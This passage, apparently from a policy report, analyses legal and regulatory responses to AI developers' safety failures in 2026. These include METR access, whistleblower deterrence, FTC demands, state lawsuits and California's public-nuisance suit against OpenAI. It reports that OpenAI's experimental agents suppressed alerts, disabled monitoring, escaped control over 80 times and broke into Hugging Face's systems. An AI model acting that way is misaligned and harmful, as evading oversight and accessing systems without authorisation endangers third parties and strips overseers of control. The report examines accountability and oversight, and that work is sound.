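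Anthropic chose a clearer arrangement. In October it announced that METR's staff would have "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal systems. It told employees to share information with METR except in listed categories that it considered likely to leak, such as model architectures. Anthropic acted on its September pledge before OpenAI announced its agreements, although the Albanian report said OpenAI appeared to be first. Anthropic employees can tell in advance which subjects to avoid, but excluding model architectures would also have kept METR away from the designs that most worried Korbak and Balesni.

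The evidence that the dismissals deterred other staff from speaking up comes mainly from the three researchers. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". Korbak and Wang both have an interest in this account, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it publicly. OpenAI's leadership told staff in a memo that it "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which may have reassured some employees.

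Before the dismissals, staff had been fairly willing to take a public position. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees who signed a summer petition for slower AI development. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues takes less courage than telling an evaluator that a particular manager ignored a warning.

Research on other industries suggests that the fear is realistic. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17 per cent of them, more than auditors or the SEC. In 82 per cent of cases where the employee's name was known, that person was dismissed, resigned under pressure or saw their job change significantly.

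Money also affects whether people speak up. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that workers made more complaints about workplace safety when US states raised unemployment benefits, which makes losing a job less costly. An AI researcher can usually find another job quickly, but may have far more to lose in shares. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk in 2024 when he refused to sign an exit agreement that barred criticism of the company. Few people could afford to do the same, and counts of whistleblowers leave out those who stayed silent for that reason.

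These studies concern fraud and workplace hazards, mostly reported to authorities, so they cannot show how many OpenAI employees now avoid METR. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could get a better idea by comparing the number of reports to the anonymous Integrity Line before and after 1 October, or by commissioning a confidential staff survey. Evaluators could also record how many employees decline to speak to them.

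Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Its agreement with Apollo Research in November did so in part. Staff now know more about what is allowed, but they may not criticise a manager to the evaluators in confidence. An employee with such a criticism would have to take it to a government official instead, and would need to be fairly sure that the law recognises the danger involved.

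## Federal Trade Commission demands and state lawsuits, June to November 2026

An employee who takes a safety concern to a government official is better protected if the company may have broken a law. Few laws concern AI risk directly, so officials have often turned to general consumer law. Between June and November 2026, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and ten state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Nine sued over ChatGPT's effects on its users, and California's sued over the Hugging Face breach and what OpenAI had told the public about its testing.

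### How consumer law applies to safety claims

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair business practices, and most states have similar laws. A deception case depends heavily on the company's exact words. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), for example, quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which is probably too vague for a court to call false. California alleges that OpenAI also assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight, a claim that could be checked against logs.

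A practice can be unfair even if the company said nothing false. To be unfair under the FTC Act, it must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the injury must outweigh any benefits to consumers or competition. People who kept data on Hugging Face could hardly have protected themselves from OpenAI's agents. But the FTC would find it harder to prove substantial injury, because nobody has reported large losses from the breach. A small chance of a future disaster is also difficult to present as a "likely" injury.

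The FTC does not have to prove that managers meant to deceive or harm anyone. Internal warnings are still valuable evidence, because they can show that a public statement was false and that the company knew it. If an executive reads in an email that nobody monitors certain tests, and the company then tells customers that it monitors every test, the email would be strong evidence of deception.

Consumer law also widens whistleblower protection for employees. A misleading safety claim can violate California's Unfair Competition Law, so the state's general whistleblower statute can protect an employee who reports one to the attorney general. When California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced his subpoena to OpenAI, his office encouraged anyone with information about similar incidents to come forward.

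### From an FTC demand to a court order

Before FTC staff can send a civil investigative demand, the commissioners must pass a resolution allowing compulsory demands on the subject, and a commissioner must sign the demand. A recipient that objects must discuss its objections with staff before asking the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. The two sides often settle disputes in these discussions, for example by agreeing whose files the company will search.

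If the FTC has to go to court to enforce the demand, the judge considers whether the agency has authority to investigate the subject and whether the information is reasonably relevant. The agency does not have to show that the company broke the law, so it usually wins, though the dispute can take months.

After staff review the evidence, the commissioners vote on whether they have reason to believe the company violated the law. If they do, they can bring the case before the agency's administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction. A company that loses before the administrative judge can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal appeals court, but many companies settle first.

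The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC cannot use its main injunction power to recover money for consumers. The agency can still seek refunds after an administrative case, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

The FTC can seek more than $50,000 per violation from a company that breaks an existing order or certain rules, such as those on children's online privacy. The agency has no such rule on how developers test AI models. A first order therefore matters mostly because the company can be fined for breaking it. Facebook paid no fine when it settled FTC privacy charges in 2011, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 over violations of the resulting order.

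### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had received an FTC demand before. In July 2023 the Washington Post published a 20-page demand in which the agency asked how OpenAI protected personal data, dealt with false statements that ChatGPT made about real people, and assessed risks before releasing a model. No complaint or settlement from that inquiry is publicly known, and outsiders cannot tell whether the agency closed it or what it learned.

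The FTC started a new inquiry in the summer of 2026 and later said it was investigating AI companies. About two weeks after that statement, on 15 October, Axios reported that the agency had sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the FTC had subpoenaed both companies for information about potential consumer protection violations, but declined to say more.

The other details come from Axios, which relied on an unnamed source. According to Engadget's summary of the Axios report, the FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and information about privacy policies. The source also said the agency plans to question top executives at both companies and later send demands to other AI companies.

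The request for marketing materials makes sense because the agency has to prove deception. Its staff can compare the companies' advertising with the incident records. If the two conflict, staff can ask executives who approved the advertising and whether those people had seen the records.

The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also on a White House AI task force that Engadget described as more interested in American industry leadership than in regulation. His role there might make him reluctant to sue, but he would have had little reason to send the demands if he wanted to leave the companies alone.

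### Florida and the eight other states

On 1 June 2026, about six weeks before the breach, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Uthmeier alleged that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while suppressing internal safety warnings. His office had also opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

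Florida alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for only one week before launching it in May 2024, and that when safety staff demanded more time, "Altman personally overruled them", as quoted in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The state also alleges that OpenAI's preparedness team later admitted the process had been "squeezed". OpenAI had denied in July 2024 that it cut corners on safety.

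Five senators cited reports of rushed testing in a letter to OpenAI that month, but they could only ask for an explanation. If Florida's case goes far enough, the state can question the safety staff and Altman under oath.

Florida is also suing Altman personally, alleging that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features to release. If a court held him liable for overruling safety staff, executives at other developers would have a personal reason to take their own staff's safety objections seriously, but also to avoid putting their decisions in writing.

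Four of Florida's ten counts concern deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. The rest cover negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Strict product liability could greatly help Florida, because the state would have to prove that ChatGPT was defective but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI could respond that a chatbot is a service, not a product. Florida says it is bringing no federal claims, which makes it harder for the company to move the case to federal court.

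Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced suits on 14 October. Each state filed separately (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), although news reports often describe a single lawsuit. The states coordinated and used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages. Many of their claims resemble those that Meta settled in August.

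The eight states allege that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging self-harm. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These cases could reveal how the company reviews its products but are unlikely to reveal much about how it contains experimental agents.

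### California's path to a lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation into the breach in September 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI around 1 October and sued the company on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* called his suit the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Suing was a political risk because the AI industry had become important to California's finances. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reported that, according to budget projections, investment in the industry had helped turn a multibillion-dollar state deficit into a surplus.

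California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. It alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so.

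A court can enforce a subpoena, but it would decide only what OpenAI had to hand over. By suing over the company's conduct, Bonta can seek documents and testimony and also ask the court to order changes to that conduct.

OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Representative Greg Casar had not obtained such a count with his August letter, and the European Commission was still asking for one on 6 November. California had therefore gained important information, even if Bonta considered the company's answers inadequate.

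#### The unfair competition claim

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To prove that a statement was fraudulent under this law, the attorney general has to show that it was likely to deceive the public, but does not have to show that a customer believed it and lost money. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its internal policies.

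He also alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. This could support the claim that the company's practices were unlawful, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on violations of other laws, and computer crime laws ban unauthorised access. But computer crime laws usually require someone to have acted knowingly, and OpenAI could argue that none of its staff knew what the agents were doing.

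The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, and press reports describe only the unfair competition and nuisance claims. Bonta could still use a violation of SB 53 to show that OpenAI acted unlawfully, but he would have to identify a duty that the company broke, such as the duty to follow its published framework. If he relied on the duty to report incidents, he would have to overcome the state's own position that the breach was not reportable.

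#### The nuisance claim

In California, a public nuisance affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer. According to IBTimes UK, he also argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. If he wins, the court can order OpenAI to remove the source of the danger, a remedy called abatement.

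#### Internal culture and missed warnings

The California Attorney General alleges that the breach resulted from a culture inside OpenAI that puts growth and developing models quickly ahead of safety. Culture is not a violation in itself, but it supports his argument that OpenAI could have foreseen the breach. It could also affect the penalty, because a judge must consider how serious, persistent and wilful the violations were.

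The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The difference could matter a great deal, because staff missing the signs would mean OpenAI's monitoring was poor, while managers who saw and ignored them would have knowingly taken a risk with other people's systems.

On this point, the emails the two employees reportedly sent executives about weak monitoring are more useful to the state than an automatic alert that nobody read. Bonta's lawyers can now seek the original emails and the executives' replies, and question the people who wrote them.

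#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals.

A company generally cannot excuse an unlawful practice by showing that competitors do the same, but OpenAI could still use the comparison to argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. Bonta had also said in September that his office was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, so he may sue other developers too.

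Four private groups have already taken the wider approach, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same California law in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want court orders but not fines. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct.

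### What the penalties could amount to

California is seeking $2,500 per violation. If the judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000. IBTimes UK reports that the state wants the penalty from each defendant, which would bring the total to $400,000 for the two OpenAI entities named in the complaint. The table compares this with penalties under other laws, assuming officials could prove a violation of each.

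| Law | Maximum penalty | Maximum if each of 80 incidents counts once | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, per defendant | $200,000, or $400,000 from two defendants | How the judge counts violations |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation, depending on severity | $80 million | An incident is not necessarily a violation |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | No fine for a first violation | $0 | Whether the company later breaks an order |
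| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion | Whether the Act covers models in testing |

The EU figure does not depend on the number of incidents, but in California the number of violations could matter more than the maximum for each one. If the judge counted each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face as a separate violation, the maximum for that incident would be about $1.75 million per defendant.

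The claim that OpenAI misled the public could lead to a much larger penalty, because California courts can count each misleading communication, or each person it reached, as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set it at $1,250 per violation, which works out to roughly 240,000 violations.

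If a misleading safety claim reached a million Californians and the judge counted each one as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion for each OpenAI defendant. But the state would have to show how many people the claim reached, and few ChatGPT users read technical documents about testing. The judge must also consider the company's assets and can impose much less than the maximum.

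A $400,000 fine would be trivial for OpenAI, but a court order could change how it works. Reuters reported that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI develop and test its models safely. An enforceable order would need to be much more specific. For example, it might require the company to monitor every agent during a test and stop the test if nobody responds to an alert.

Complying with such an order could delay training or a product launch, which would cost OpenAI far more than the fine. If OpenAI disobeyed, it would risk contempt of court. A judge could also appoint an independent monitor with a right to examine internal records, whereas the outside evaluators see only what OpenAI agrees to show them.

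California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits may be hard to calculate, because OpenAI never sold the internal model that carried out most of the attack. The state could argue that the company saved money by neglecting safeguards, or that the tests helped it develop products it sold.

### Whether lawsuits discourage disclosure

Much of the evidence against OpenAI came from the company itself. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cited OpenAI's early October disclosure that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. His public statement also included the company's count of more than 80 incidents. Lawyers at other developers may well conclude that it is safer not to publish such information.

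They may even discourage their companies from looking for incidents. A developer that investigates every unusual event will usually find more problems than one that hardly looks, and a court may see only the higher total. Staff who expect a lawsuit may write less down, which would leave outside evaluators and regulators less to examine.

Bonta can reply that he is suing over weak safeguards and misleading claims, not over OpenAI's decision to report incidents. He also alleges that the company refused to give him details of all the incidents it knew about. Even before the lawsuit, according to Reuters, developers often disclosed incidents weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

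On 16 September, OpenAI also published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". By then, the breach had already exposed the company to legal risk. It is too early to know whether the California suit will make OpenAI less willing to keep that promise.

Officials could reduce the legal risk of prompt disclosure without protecting every company that admits a mistake. In American aviation, a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it through a NASA system within ten days. A similar rule could protect AI developers that promptly report an escape, while keeping full penalties for those that hide an incident or mislead the public. California's legislature would need to write such a rule, because a promise from Bonta would not bind other states.

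### Nuisance law and slow courts

Public nuisance law originally covered problems such as blocked roads and polluted water, and judges disagree about how far it extends to modern business. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes despite knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's Supreme Court took a narrower view in 2021, when it overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids.

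In the opioid case, the harm came from a product that the company had sold and no longer controlled, but OpenAI was running its own agents, so it can't blame a customer for the breach. It can argue that breaking into particular organisations, which could sue for themselves, is different from harming the public. Bonta will probably have to show that the danger is widespread and continuing. Further escapes would strengthen his case, while evidence that OpenAI's new safeguards work would weaken it. If the nuisance claim fails, he can still pursue the unfair competition claim.

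Either claim could take years. Local governments in California filed the lead paint case in 2000 and settled it in 2019. Elon Musk's federal lawsuit against OpenAI took almost two years to reach trial, and during that time the company released the GPT-5 models, up to GPT-5.5. A court order that described OpenAI's current test environment in detail could easily be out of date by the time it took effect.

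Bonta could ask for a preliminary injunction, which can take effect before trial. He would have to persuade a judge that the state is likely to win and that waiting would cause more harm than the order would. Judges may be reluctant to impose technical requirements on a developer before hearing from expert witnesses.

The state can obtain evidence through pretrial discovery, in which OpenAI will have to produce relevant records or explain to the judge why it should not. Disputes over redactions will now involve the judge as well as the company and Bonta's office. Some records may become public when lawyers file them in court.

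A settlement could end the case before that happens. It might give California enforceable safeguards much sooner than a trial would, especially if OpenAI wants to resolve the lawsuit before it goes public. But if the company settled without admitting liability, the court might never decide whether its managers had ignored the warnings.
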